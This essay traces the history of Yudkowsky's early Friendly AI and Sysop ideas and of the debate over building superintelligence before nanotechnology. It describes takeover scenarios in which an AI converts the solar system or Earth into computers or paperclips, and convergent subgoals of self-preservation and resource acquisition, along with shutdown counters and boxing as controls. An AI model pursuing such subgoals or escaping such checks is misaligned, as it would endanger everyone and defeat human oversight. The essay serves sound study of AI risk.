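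The argument holds even if bad AIs are rare. Suppose each new AI has a 1% chance of being an aggressor, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* AIs is an aggressor is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for ten AIs, 63% for a hundred and over 99% for five hundred. If the first AI became a Sysop, later AIs would add no further risk and the total would stay at 1%, but nobody would have a defended polis to escape to if that first AI was an aggressor. A coalition of good AIs could also police newcomers, although if it did this reliably it would be much like a Sysop.

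Better defences would not have satisfied Yudkowsky either. If a polis could make itself impregnable, its ruler could create trillions of conscious beings and torture them, and nobody outside could rescue them. If attack was instead stronger than defence, one aggressor could destroy everyone within reach. A Sysop underneath all the polises would prevent both.

Yudkowsky did not want programmers to build the Sysop scenario into the AI. In his view, whether a Sysop was a good idea depended on facts that a superintelligence would understand better than he did. If it was unsafe to trust any single entity with so much power, a Friendly AI would recognise this and allow several independent civilisations instead. Leaving the decision to the AI is reasonable if its goals are right, but it gives people no separate check in case they are wrong.

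The Sysop is a fuller version of the protector that Yudkowsky wanted in January 2000. It could stop a nanotechnological war because it would already control matter at the same scale as the weapons operate.

### Nanotechnology as the deadline

Yudkowsky still wanted AI to come before nanotechnology, which he called the "deadline" for AI in the glossary. He also still worried more about weapons than about accidents. He thought Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), which tried to calculate how quickly replicators could turn the living world into copies of themselves, was too optimistic.

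In the policy chapter, Yudkowsky considered whether AI or nanotechnology should come first. He believed that AI was intrinsically safer, but said that what mattered was how much success with one would reduce the danger from the other. A Friendly AI could protect people from nanotechnology, while safe nanotechnology would do much less to make an AI Friendly.

Yudkowsky thought a Friendly AI would help even if it never became a Sysop. An AI of about human ability, working in a nanotechnology laboratory, could develop defences enthusiastically and refuse to work on weapons. This was a slightly more hopeful view of defence than he had held in 1999, when he dismissed Drexler's active shields as a pipe dream. But the future he was describing, in which AIs live as ordinary citizens, was other people's idea, and he did not expect AIs to stay near the human level for long.

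Fear of nanotechnology also affected how safe an AI had to be before its makers launched it. Ideally, it would be so obviously Friendly that anyone would trust it more than an uploaded human. If it wasn't, Yudkowsky wanted its makers to compare the risk of launching today's AI with the risk of launching tomorrow's improved one. The difference should be small compared with the danger of waiting, which for him included military nanotechnology, biological warfare and somebody else's unFriendly AI.

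Suppose those dangers add up to a 0.5% chance of disaster each month, and the AI is already very likely to be Friendly. Another month of work is then worthwhile if it raises the AI's chance of being Friendly by more than about half a percentage point. This rule is much more cautious than his January 2000 plan, which said humanity was in no position to be picky about the kind of Singularity it got. It could justify delay, but someone who feared nanotechnology more would be willing to launch a less safe AI.

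### UnFriendly AI and the Riemann Hypothesis

Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence that was not Friendly and was loose on the internet was "definitely a total loss for humanity". He thought the same was probably true of one locked in a basement with only a text terminal, so he did not believe that keeping an AI away from laboratories would be enough. In the policy chapter he noted that "badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth on Bostrom's list of eleven ways humanity might suddenly go extinct. He wrote in the glossary entry for "unFriendly" that such a transhuman AI "exterminates humanity and disassembles us for spare atoms".

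The book gives the example of the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe", which Yudkowsky remembered hearing in some form from Marvin Minsky. Someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. To get more computing power, the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computers, killing everyone.

Creating Friendly AI introduced the example as a sceptic's typical response to a one-paragraph definition of Friendliness. It argued that the example is upsetting because everyone in the audience, including the sceptic, already knows that this would be unfriendly, and that an AI that fully understood whatever people use to make that judgement would not make the mistake. Later, the book returned to the example and considered two ways it could happen.

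In the first, the AI wants the proof as a way to help people, but it does not think far enough ahead to realise that converting the solar system would kill them. Yudkowsky thought this was very unlikely. Even a simple check on how many grams of matter an action would affect could prompt the AI to think harder first. An AI clever enough to convert the solar system would also be clever enough to notice the consequences, and programmers would see many similar but smaller mistakes in the laboratory before a fatal one.

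In the second, the proof is the AI's ultimate goal. Cleverness would not help here, because the AI could know that everyone would die and have no reason to care. Yudkowsky agreed that this would lead to catastrophe, but thought programmers would have to be astonishingly stupid and reckless to build such an AI. He conceded that milder forms of the error were common. People who wanted to control AIs often proposed giving them a fixed ultimate goal that the people themselves valued only as a means to something else.

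Yudkowsky's discussion of "convergent subgoals" suggests that the proof is not a special case. Many ultimate goals lead an AI to the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and becoming more effective, because these help with almost anything. Exceptions include an AI whose ultimate goal is to shut itself down, which will not try to survive, and one that can finish its task permanently, which has no reason to keep itself running afterwards. Yudkowsky concluded that convergent subgoals were "not a killer problem for Friendly AI", since a Friendly AI would pursue them only when they served its Friendly goals. But he said they would help people predict the behaviour of an AI whose Friendliness had completely failed.

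Together, these ideas come close to the later picture of AI using nanotechnology to kill everyone. An AI with almost any ambitious goal has a reason to get more power and material, including the material in people, and the protein route could supply the machinery. An unFriendly AI could order proteins too, but Yudkowsky described the protein route as an example of what a Transition Guide could do, about a hundred pages after he discussed convergent subgoals.

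### Why did the danger stay in the background?

The book's subject is part of the reason. Yudkowsky was writing about how to make an AI Friendly, and he remarked that the "gruesome consequences of failure" technically belonged to another subject, the theory of the Singularity. He also thought readers had already absorbed too much fear of AI from films like *The Matrix* and *Terminator 2*, in which machines resent their makers and rebel. He argued at length that resentment and selfishness evolved and would not appear in an AI by themselves. He worried that programmers who treated their AI as an enemy would pile up restrictions instead of giving it good goals.

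Yudkowsky thought a well-designed AI could recover from its programmers' mistakes, which he regarded as nearly certain. He wanted the AI to treat what they told it about Friendliness as evidence that might be wrong, not as a definition. He used a typing error to show how it might learn this. If a programmer types "Fierndly" and then corrects it, the AI can learn that what someone types may differ from what they meant. Later it could learn that what someone believes may also be wrong. If this worked, programmers would not have to get every detail of morality right, but they would have to get the correcting mechanism right before the AI became too powerful to change.

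To guard against an AI that improved too quickly, Yudkowsky proposed a counter that would record each improvement a program made to itself. If a program normally made 1,000 improvements a day, it should stop improving after making 50,000 without a programmer's approval, and at 51,000 it should save its work and shut down. He recommended some version of this for every self-improving program, however primitive. He thought Douglas Lenat had taken a real though tiny risk with Eurisko, an early program that rewrote its own rules. It disturbed him that apparently nobody had considered this risk, whereas the Manhattan Project's physicists had calculated whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

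Yudkowsky expected Friendliness to be a small part of the work of building an AI. He predicted that even a project in a great hurry would spend at least ten times as many programmer-hours on the rest of the AI. A careless team would therefore save less than a tenth of the total work, and differences in funding and talent would probably matter more. This prediction came from his own theory, and nobody had built an AI to test it on. He limited it to a world with just enough computing power for AI. With far more computing power, researchers could breed AIs by trial and error, and making them Friendly might become the largest part of the job. He wrote that humanity might then survive ten leading projects, but not a hundred.

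This was also why he thought delay would not help. The more computing power people have, the less ingenuity they need to build an AI, but making one Friendly depends on understanding, and faster computers do not make that easier. At first, only exceptionally able researchers could build an AI, and he hoped they could make it Friendly too. Later, any good programmer might be able to build one, and eventually somebody might do so by accident. He concluded that it would be best to create Friendly AI soon after computers first became powerful enough.

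The argument shows that letting computing power get ahead of the theory of Friendliness would be dangerous. It does not show that more time would be useless, because researchers could use the time to improve the theory, and Yudkowsky expected to improve his "with time and experience". A delay would have looked much better if computing had also slowed down. He opposed slowing computing because other dangerous technologies would continue to advance in the meantime, so his case against delay depended partly on nanotechnology.

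The institute published *SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* on the same day as the book, following the example of the nanotechnologists. The Foresight Institute had drawn up its own guidelines during and after a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. It released the first public version in June 2000 to help research proceed safely (*Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology*, 2000). In the book, Yudkowsky advised companies that thought their AI might eventually pass the human level to add each structural safeguard one stage before the AI needed it, and to start with the tenth of the moral content that would provide nine tenths of the benefit.

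Yudkowsky did not want governments to enforce such advice. One of Foresight's rules was that a replicator should encrypt its own blueprint so that any copying error would scramble it. An inspector could check this fairly easily, but could not easily check whether programmers had been honest with themselves about what they were teaching an AI. Yudkowsky compared a law requiring Friendliness to a law requiring well-organised computer code, which bad programmers would only appear to obey. He also rejected the computer scientist Bill Joy's proposal to give up the most dangerous technologies, because he thought humanity was not united enough to do it.

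Instead, he relied on the brightest researchers to run the most advanced projects and to understand Friendliness best. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, called the institute's neglect of politics a fundamental error. Yudkowsky's account of computing power supports part of this criticism. If AI gets easier to build every year while Friendliness stays just as hard, eventually some people will be able to build an AI but not make it Friendly.

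## Who else argued that superintelligence should come first, and who disagreed?

Bostrom (2002) made a case similar to Yudkowsky's for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology. He published it in an academic journal as *Existential Risks*, after presenting an earlier version at a Foresight Institute meeting in April 2001. He defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He ranked the sudden ways this could happen roughly by probability, with deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, badly programmed superintelligence fourth and a nanotechnological accident sixth.

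He put misuse at the top because he thought a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to build than a defence against it, so the weapon might exist for some time without the defence. A ban would be hard to enforce because replicators, unlike nuclear weapons, would not require rare isotopes or large factories.

Bostrom recommended what he called differential technological development, which meant trying to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. He doubted that anyone could stop a feasible technology with large commercial value, but thought people could affect how fast technologies arrived and perhaps in what order. He counted superintelligence as protective. It had its own dangers, but he thought people would have to face those at some point anyway. If it came early, it could advise on policy and speed up nanotechnology research, which would shorten the time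 between the first dangerous replicators and adequate defences. Like Yudkowsky, he thought nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. His main exception was that nanotechnology would make uploading much easier, which would matter if uploading was a better route to superintelligence than AI.

Faster research would bring both the weapon and the defence sooner, but it could still reduce the risk by shortening the gap between them. Suppose human researchers would need two years to build a dangerous replicator and ten to build a reliable defence, and that each year in between carries a 3% risk of catastrophe. The total risk over those eight years is about 22%. If a superintelligence made all the research ten times as fast, the gap would be under ten months and the risk about 2%. The benefit would be smaller if attackers made better use of the faster research than defenders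 did.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky did not arrive at this view independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence for it than it would otherwise be. They cited each other's work, and in an email of 30 April 2001 that made the same argument, Yudkowsky asked whether Bostrom's paper was out yet.

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described a superintelligence that could use nanotechnology to help people or to destroy them. He expected the first one to quickly develop molecular manufacturing and weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. It could eliminate disease and poverty, but it might also have no rivals, so nobody could stop it from pursuing its top goal. If that goal was to make as many paperclips as possible, it would turn the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. He also worried that its makers might design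 it to serve only themselves, or that it might create a world that looked good but had irreversibly lost something essential.

He wanted the designers of a superintelligence to give it a friendly top goal. He expected it to keep that goal, because something that wants to help people would not choose to lose that desire. He concluded that the overall risk would probably be lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". Taking care can cause delay, and he did not say how much delay was acceptable.

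### How much difference would the order make?

Bostrom gave no probabilities for this argument, but made-up ones can illustrate it. Suppose nanotechnology has a 20% chance of destroying humanity if it comes before superintelligence, and superintelligence has a 30% chance of doing so whether it comes first or second.

- If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 30%, because a safe superintelligence then takes care of nanotechnology.
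- If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both. The chance of that is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so the total risk is 44%.

If the nanotechnology risk is *N* and the superintelligence risk is *A*, putting nanotechnology first raises the total risk from *A* to 1 − (1 − *N*)(1 − *A*), an increase of *N*(1 − *A*). The increase is positive unless nanotechnology is harmless or superintelligence is certain to kill everyone.

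The argument assumes that a safe superintelligence would remove the nanotechnology risk entirely, and that superintelligence would be equally dangerous in either order. Changing these assumptions can make a large difference:

| Assumption | Total risk, superintelligence first | Total risk, nanotechnology first |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30% | 44% |
| Safe superintelligence removes only half the nanotechnology risk | 37% | 44% |
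| Haste to be first raises the AI risk to 44% | 44% | 44% |
| Extra time lowers the later AI risk to 12.5% | 30% | 30% |
| Faster computers raise the later AI risk to 50% | 30% | 60% |

The most serious problem with rushing to build AI before nanotechnology is that haste may make the AI more dangerous. If rushing raises the AI risk from 30% to 44%, it is no better than waiting, and above 44% it is worse. Waiting could also give researchers time to make AI safer or, as Yudkowsky feared, give careless teams enough computing power to build AI.

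The 20% estimate of nanotechnology risk should also account for the chance that Drexler's machines cannot be built. If that chance is 50%, the nanotechnology risk falls to 10%, and building superintelligence first loses its advantage once haste raises the AI risk to 37%.

All these figures assume that people will eventually build both technologies. If they never built superintelligence, they would face only the 20% risk from nanotechnology, which is lower than the risk from building both in either order.

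### Joy's case for giving up dangerous technologies

Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, proposed giving up the most dangerous technologies in his 2000 *Wired* essay, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. The Register (2000) reported that his main concern was destructive self-replication made possible by genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He considered these technologies more dangerous than twentieth-century weapons of mass destruction.

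Joy explained his reasoning in Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy*, also from 2000. He thought that as the three fields came to depend more on computers, making something dangerous would get easier until almost anyone could do it. Something that copied itself could then do far more harm than the person who released it could do directly. He worried less about a James Bond villain than about an ordinary business venture that went disastrously wrong. He did not expect defences to keep up, because a defence against engineered viruses would have to stop every one of them, including new kinds.

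He thought technology was changing about a thousand times faster than human culture, and admitted that society lacked the institutions to control it. But he thought people might avoid the danger if they could agree that they would eventually get where they wanted to go and did not need to rush.

Joy also distrusted technological protectors. Robert Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* had concluded that defences against runaway replicators were feasible but would take significant effort. According to Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Joy called a protective shield of this kind "outlandishly dangerous" and could not imagine anyone trying to deploy it. The objection applies even more strongly to a superintelligence able to restrain every government on Earth. In a later talk, excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy on steering the future to lower-risk*,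 Joy said that more technology could not solve a problem with how technology is managed.

Yudkowsky thought humanity was too divided to follow Joy's advice. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he argued that people united enough to give up AI could more easily end world hunger or make every country a liberal democracy. He suggested that anyone who hoped to halt progress in computing should first get the whole world to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses. If most countries banned AI, he argued, computers would keep improving until somebody outside the ban could build an AI, and the ban would also make it harder to teach researchers about Friendliness.

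He thought giving up the use of a technology was more realistic than preventing its invention. A ban on human cloning could work reasonably well even if a few people broke it, because cloning would still be rare, but a ban on self-improving AI or self-copying machines would fail as soon as one group built one. He preferred to choose which technology should come first and help develop it, which could do some good even with few supporters. A ban would achieve nothing until its supporters had enough political power to impose it.

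Members of the nanotechnology community made similar points. In the Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM*, Ralph Merkle argued that a 99.99% effective ban would leave the work to the 0.01% who ignored it. Glenn Reynolds, a member of the institute's board, argued in its *Dangers of Nanotech "Relinquishment"* that limits might delay protective technologies and so prolong the dangerous period.

Joy's prediction supports these replies, because if almost anyone will be able to make a replicator, no government can watch everyone who might. But this is a problem with mature technology. The first assembler or the first advanced AI might well need rare expertise and an expensive laboratory, which would make the work easier for governments to slow. Merkle's standard is also too strict if the aim is to gain time, because a ban that failed after fifteen years would still have given fifteen years to prepare.

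Bostrom himself thought governments might need to restrict assemblers temporarily. He imagined that a leading laboratory had just built an assembler, other laboratories were close behind, and replicators were much easier to make than defences. In that case, he wanted a coalition of countries to limit and monitor the use of assemblers until defences were ready, and to use force against any country that would not cooperate. If a coalition could do this, nanotechnology would be less dangerous without a superintelligence, so there would be less reason to hurry to build one.

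Eugene Leitl, who argued with Yudkowsky by email in April 2001, asked only for delay, urging him to "just hold the horses until we're ready". Leitl did not care what goals AIs had if they were powerful, growing exponentially and pursuing their own agendas. He considered even a small but real chance of disaster enough reason to wait.

Yudkowsky answered that people who cannot tolerate any existential risk will make bad choices. He said they would rather try to give up a technology, with a 1% chance of avoiding all risk and a 99% chance of facing a 60% risk, than accept a definite 20% risk. Their total risk would be 59.4%, almost three times as high. But this result depends on his assumption that giving up the technology has only a 1% chance of working. With the same risks of 60% and 20%, giving it up would be the better choice if its chance of success were above two thirds.

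He also told Leitl that anyone who wanted to slow down should explain why this would reduce the risk, in at least as much detail as he had argued the opposite. Leitl could have answered that nobody yet knew how to make an AI Friendly. In the earlier example, waiting is worthwhile if it reduces the AI risk from 30% to below 12.5%, even though humanity must then face nanotechnology without an AI's help.

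### Could people defend themselves without a superintelligence?

Foresight wanted nanotechnology to go ahead, but its plans for making it safe did not depend on superintelligence. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Drexler wrote to Foresight's supporters to call for fast and open development (*Nanotechnology*, 2001). The longer the world waited, he argued, the smaller a nanotechnology project could be and the easier it would be to hide. Yudkowsky had used a similar argument about computing power to justify building AI soon.

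Drexler hoped for a decentralised defence that would work like an immune system. He took inspiration from the passengers on the fourth hijacked plane, who heard about the other attacks and organised to stop their hijackers. But the passengers had learned from attacks that had already succeeded, and if the first nanotechnological attack killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it. Drexler admitted that Foresight's guidelines mainly addressed accidents, and that ways of preventing deliberate abuse could take decades to develop and turn into policy.

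In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology drew on Freitas to argue that cleanup robots would not have to multiply as fast as the replicators they were fighting. They reasoned that such a robot would spend most of its time looking for its next target, and would find targets faster when there were more of them.

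Suppose there are *R* replicators and *D* cleanup robots. Each second, the robots destroy about *kDR* replicators, where *k* measures how good the robots are at searching, and the replicators produce *gR* new ones. The replicators decline whenever *kD* is greater than *g*, however many there are. A fixed number of robots can therefore be enough, but it may have to be very large. If the replicators double every 1,000 seconds, as in Drexler's 1986 estimate, the robots have to catch each one within about 24 minutes on average, anywhere in the soil, water or air. Replicators living on wild materials would probably copy themselves more slowly, which would give the robots more time.

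Phoenix and Treder were more worried about war and dictatorship than about replicators. They thought there was a high probability that nanotechnology would cause war, dictatorship or both before the end of the twenty-first century. Like Drexler, they thought nobody would create grey goo by accident, although a hobbyist, an apocalyptic sect or a blackmailer might build it deliberately.

Like Yudkowsky, they did not expect deterrence to work. The Cold War had two main rivals, but many countries might have nanofactories, and someone could smuggle a small one more easily than a stick of gum. Countries that could make everything they needed would also trade less and have less reason to keep the peace.

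Phoenix and Treder thought even a few months' lead might be decisive, which would give the first country to build a nanofactory a strong incentive to disarm all the others immediately. If everyone accepted this reasoning, a country that built one would know it was first, because any country that had built one earlier would already have attacked it. The result could be a world war or a global dictator. They noted that Mark Gubrud, who wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security*, did not expect anyone to get such a clear lead.

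They suggested several ways to reduce the danger:

- An open research organisation could develop defences and share them with everyone.
- Civilians could make products from tiny ready-made blocks that lacked dangerous functions, instead of using nanofactories.
- New international institutions could hold enough power to keep the peace, with safeguards against oppression.

The authors called these suggestions preliminary, and did not know whether attack or defence would have the advantage. The third suggestion resembles Yudkowsky's Sysop, since any institution strong enough to disarm every country could also oppress them. But people had experience of trying to limit the power of governments, and none with superintelligences.

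Phoenix and Treder said little about AI. They mentioned it as a likely result of the powerful computers that nanofactories could build, and referred readers to Yudkowsky's chapter in the same book, which repeated the argument for developing AI first. If they were right about the computers, a world that had just survived a nanotechnological arms race might face superintelligence soon afterwards. This is a good reason to worry about nanotechnology coming first, but it does not show that anyone could build a safe superintelligence before nanotechnology arrives.

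### Kurzweil's intelligent defences

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, author of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), wanted to use increasingly intelligent machines to defend against nanotechnology. He shared many of Joy's concerns but opposed giving up whole fields of research. In *Communications of the ACM*, he called giving up technological progress "economic suicide". In *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* (2006), he accepted narrower restrictions, such as Foresight's rule against machines that can copy themselves in the wild, but wanted exceptions for space probes and for a planetary immune system made of nanobots.

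The essay describes a two-stage attack to explain why such an immune system would have to exist in advance. First, nanobots spread around the world over several weeks, using only one in every thousand trillion of the carbon atoms in living things, so they are very hard to notice. Then they all start multiplying where they are. Increasing a thousand trillion-fold takes about fifty doublings, or about an hour and a half at 100 seconds per doubling, which is too little time for anyone to design and build a defence.

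Freitas thought a surveillance system and a stock of nanofactories would be enough for defense, because the factories could quickly make defenders that did not copy themselves. Kurzweil agreed that this would work at first. But once people combined nanotechnology with AI of at least human ability, he expected attacks to become so varied and sophisticated that the defenders would have to copy themselves too.

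Kurzweil (2006), in an article for a Terasem journal, acknowledged that deploying a self-copying immune system would look just like the first stage of the stealth attack. Joy feared that the system might turn on people. Kurzweil answered that people have autoimmune diseases but would not live long without an immune system. He took some comfort from computer viruses, which had done far less harm than the computers they infected had done good, although programmers had been able to improve their defences after each failure.

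Kurzweil thought a defence had to be more intelligent than the threat. Nanotechnology could protect people from dangerous viruses, and intelligent technology could protect them from dangerous nanotechnology, but he knew of nothing that could protect them from a hostile intelligence greater than their own. He thought no purely technical strategy would work, because such an intelligence would always find a way around measures designed by a lesser one. He expected AI to develop within human society, and partly inside human bodies and brains, so he hoped it would share people's values if they practised freedom and tolerance. He admitted that this approach was vague and not foolproof.

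Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, complained that the book described in detail the threats from genetic engineering and nanotechnology and possible defences against them, but did not adequately address the dangers of AI. Kurzweil's 2006 essay likewise discusses defences against nanobots at length but has only one paragraph on hostile AI.

Kurzweil's view supports Bostrom's claim that superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnology but nanotechnology could not protect them from superintelligence. It also makes rushing to build superintelligence much less attractive. If no technical method can make a superintelligence safe and its risk is 90% instead of 30%, building it before facing a 20% risk from nanotechnology lowers the total risk only from 92% to 90%. Haste would cancel that advantage if it raised the risk from AI by two percentage points.

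## What changed Yudkowsky's mind?

By his own account, Yudkowsky changed his mind about what a superintelligence would want. He still believed in nanotechnology. In September and October 2008, he published a series of posts on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog he shared with Robin Hanson, about his old mistakes, and called his younger selves "Eliezer1997", "Eliezer2001" and so on. He recalled believing that any sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and then do it. In 2000 he started planning for the possibility that this was wrong, and in late 2002 he abandoned the belief completely.

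The posts are a memoir. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky warned that he wasn't sure what order things had happened in, or even in which years. He wrote that he couldn't stand reading his old work and that people who had been there had already corrected him once. Much of the old work survives, so readers can check some of what he remembered.

### AI first, for a new reason

According to *My Best and Worst Mistake*, Yudkowsky wanted in 1996 a mind that could build nanotechnology. He refused to define intelligence because he had seen AI researchers define it as something easy, build that, and announce success. He had in mind "something powerful enough to take stars apart for raw material". So he expected from the start that a superintelligence would have enormous power over matter, and this part of his view never changed.

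In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky described growing up with the belief that people who warned about new technology were nearly always wrong. He first had doubts in 1997 or 1998, during a debate about whether defence against nanotechnology would be easy. Some fellow enthusiasts talked about unbreakable walls of diamond-like material. He pointed out that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon, that attack had been beating defence since 1945, and that people could not even secure computer networks, where they could inspect and control every bit.

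By the end of the debate, Yudkowsky had noticed for the first time that intelligent life might not survive. He decided that AI had to be developed at full speed so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. He had already planned to do this, but now he had "a different reason".

If Yudkowsky remembered this correctly, he already planned to build AI quickly when fear of nanotechnology gave him a better argument for it. The fear also made the plan harder to question. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he recalled that he had gone ahead with his best guess about morality because he did not want to slow down and look for exact definitions while nanoweapons might arrive first.

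### The argument that a superintelligence would do right

The best guess was an argument he dated to 1997. It starts from the question of whether life has any meaning, which for him was the question of whether some outcomes really are better than others. Let *p* be the probability that they are. If they aren't, all outcomes have the same value and it makes no difference what anyone does. The advantage of building a superintelligence over not building one is then:

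*p* × (advantage if life has meaning) + (1 − *p*) × 0

The second term is always zero, so Yudkowsky thought he could ignore it and act as if life had meaning. He didn't know what the meaning was. Philosophers had failed to settle the question in 2,500 years, so he concluded that it was too hard for humans and that a superintelligence would have to answer it. He reasoned that anyone who objected that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity was saying either that doing so was right or that nothing was right. If nothing was right, it could not be wrong to build one.

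This leaves out the possibility of a superintelligence that knows what is right but doesn't care. Let *r* be the chance that the AI doesn't care, *G* the gain if it does what is right, and *L* the loss if it doesn't care and destroys everything of value. Compared with leaving the world as it is, building the AI is worth *p* × [(1 − *r*)*G* − *rL*]. This is positive only if *r* is less than *G*/(*G* + *L*), which is one half when the loss is as big as the gain. Yudkowsky had in effect set *r* to zero without noticing. By 2008 he thought he had mistakenly treated "should" as a kind of force that would make any mind do what it concluded it should do.

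In an email of December 2004, Yudkowsky traced the mistake to his childhood, when his parents and others kept telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality or emotional maturity. He thought this was false of humans, and arguing against it led him to assume that the connection would hold for AIs too. But even if cleverer people do tend to behave better, they all start with roughly the same emotions, and an AI need not have any of them. As Bostrom replied in 1998, some very intelligent people are wicked, so the connection isn't reliable even among humans.

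Neither half of Yudkowsky's early position was new. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) collects earlier versions of both. In 1982 I. J. Good suggested that people might have to build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems of making a machine ethical. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec admitted that intelligent machines threatened human existence, but thought there was little choice about rushing towards them. He expected a deadly virus, an asteroid or some other disaster sooner or later, and thought a bigger and more capable culture would have a better chance of surviving it. In Yudkowsky's version, the disaster was much more urgent.

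The case for AI as a guardian depended on this belief about morality, because if intelligence guarantees good behaviour, a more powerful guardian means more protection. But if an extremely intelligent mind can want anything at all, a claim Bostrom later named the orthogonality thesis, the same power makes the guardian the most dangerous thing anyone could build, even if nothing about nanotechnology changes.

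### A fallback morality

Yudkowsky's doubts began with what seemed to him a very small problem. By his account in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, it occurred to him in 2000 that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. His theory implied that there would be nothing right about respecting their preferences in a meaningless world. But those people would still have a reason to oppose his project and support one that promised to leave them alive. He hated the idea of people fighting over the Singularity, and had thought he had proved that they had no reason to.

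He was also thinking of Brian Atkins, who funded the Singularity Institute and presumably did not want to die in either case. Yudkowsky felt that someone who helps out of altruism should get what he thinks he is paying for. So he asked how a programmer would write a fallback morality into an AI, in case superintelligences did not get their motives from pure logic.

Yudkowsky later thought the reasons mattered much less than the work they led to. Until then he had been able to leave morality to the superintelligence, but now he had to think about what a programmer would put into the machine. The date is plausible, because Atkins co-founded the institute in July 2000 and Yudkowsky was writing about Friendliness by that autumn.

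The result was *Creating Friendly AI*. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky said that treating Friendliness as a contingency plan gave him a line of retreat. A mistake in his theory of morality would no longer doom the Singularity, so he could admit a 10% chance that he was wrong, and later 20%, without ever facing one huge mistake. But it also meant that he never had to rethink the plan. He gave up the open-source project but repeated his old arguments against restricting technology, and he still planned to start programming as soon as the institute had the money.

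### Optimization processes

By his own account, Yudkowsky finally gave up the old view because of a science fiction story. In 2002 he was writing a paper, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, in which he contrasted human foresight with natural selection's lack of it. A reader named Emil Gilliam asked whether Yudkowsky's AI design was too close to the human mind. Yudkowsky answered that people probably couldn't build a completely alien mind, because they wouldn't understand it well enough to put it together. He later thought this was like supposing that a flying machine must have feathers.

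Yudkowsky's unfinished story involved a physical effect that forced a particular outcome. If A led to B and B led to C, then forcing C to happen also forced A and B to happen. The effect had no mind and had not evolved, but it still steered events. He gave human intelligence, natural selection and this plot device a common name, "optimization process", meaning a process that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

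People tend to imagine something with a goal as someone who wants it, and who might therefore wonder whether it is worth wanting or realise that the programmers meant something else. It is much harder to imagine a physical process doing this. Yudkowsky came to picture an AI as such a process, with a model that predicts the results of possible actions and a utility function that scores those results. The AI takes the actions that lead to high scores. With a different utility function, the same machinery would steer towards a different future, and nothing in it would prevent this.

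He then re-examined his 1997 design and concluded that, so far as it was coherent, it would have killed everyone for no reason. It would have turned everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. An AI that collects resources useful for any purpose while it looks for the right one would probably do this, since it would never stop collecting if there were no purpose it would recognise as right.

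Roko, a commenter on the post, objected that not every mind is an optimization process of this kind. He had seen no evidence that minds become optimizers as they modify themselves, and thought it would be dangerous to commit to building an optimizer. Yudkowsky agreed that humans do not maximize a utility function, but thought the insight still held.

The argument still holds as a claim about what is possible, because one very capable optimizer with bad goals is enough to show that intelligence does not guarantee good behaviour. How likely such an AI is depends on how people build AIs and how many of the goals they might give one would turn out well. Yudkowsky thought very few would. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he compared people who went ahead with building AI anyway to people who ask how anyone can be so sure they won't win the lottery.

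### Why the race stopped mattering

According to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky decided in late 2002 that he had to stop, and to say that he didn't yet know how to build a safe AI. He had accepted for years that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, but he had assumed that if humanity survived to reach a Singularity, it would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost". Now he thought his own project could end everything, however good his arguments for it were and however much worse other projects might be. In *Beyond the Reach of God* he traced his mistake to a disbelief that the future was vulnerable, though he had never held that disbelief as an explicit opinion.

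This undermined the case for racing to build AI before nanotechnology, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose humanity has only a 10% chance of surviving nanotechnology without an AI. If a hurried AI has a 50% chance of turning out well, the figure Yudkowsky gave in 1999, hurrying is better even if a later AI would be perfectly safe, because waiting gives at most a 10% chance of a good outcome. If the danger from nanotechnology stays the same but a hurried AI has only a 1% chance of turning out well, waiting is better as long as the later AI has more than a 10% chance.

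Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in the comments that other people might not wait. He expected that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race. Another reader answered that there is no point in building AI sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome.

Yudkowsky had already accepted that this kind of race existed. In the December 2004 email to Justin Corwin, he wrote that someone had to build a Friendly AI before someone else "hacks together a self-improving thing that goes FOOM", meaning that it improves extremely fast. He now wanted to beat careless AI developers rather than nanotechnologists, but he no longer thought being first was enough. He told Corwin that being the best project counted for nothing if the project wasn't good enough.

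### Do the documents support his memory?

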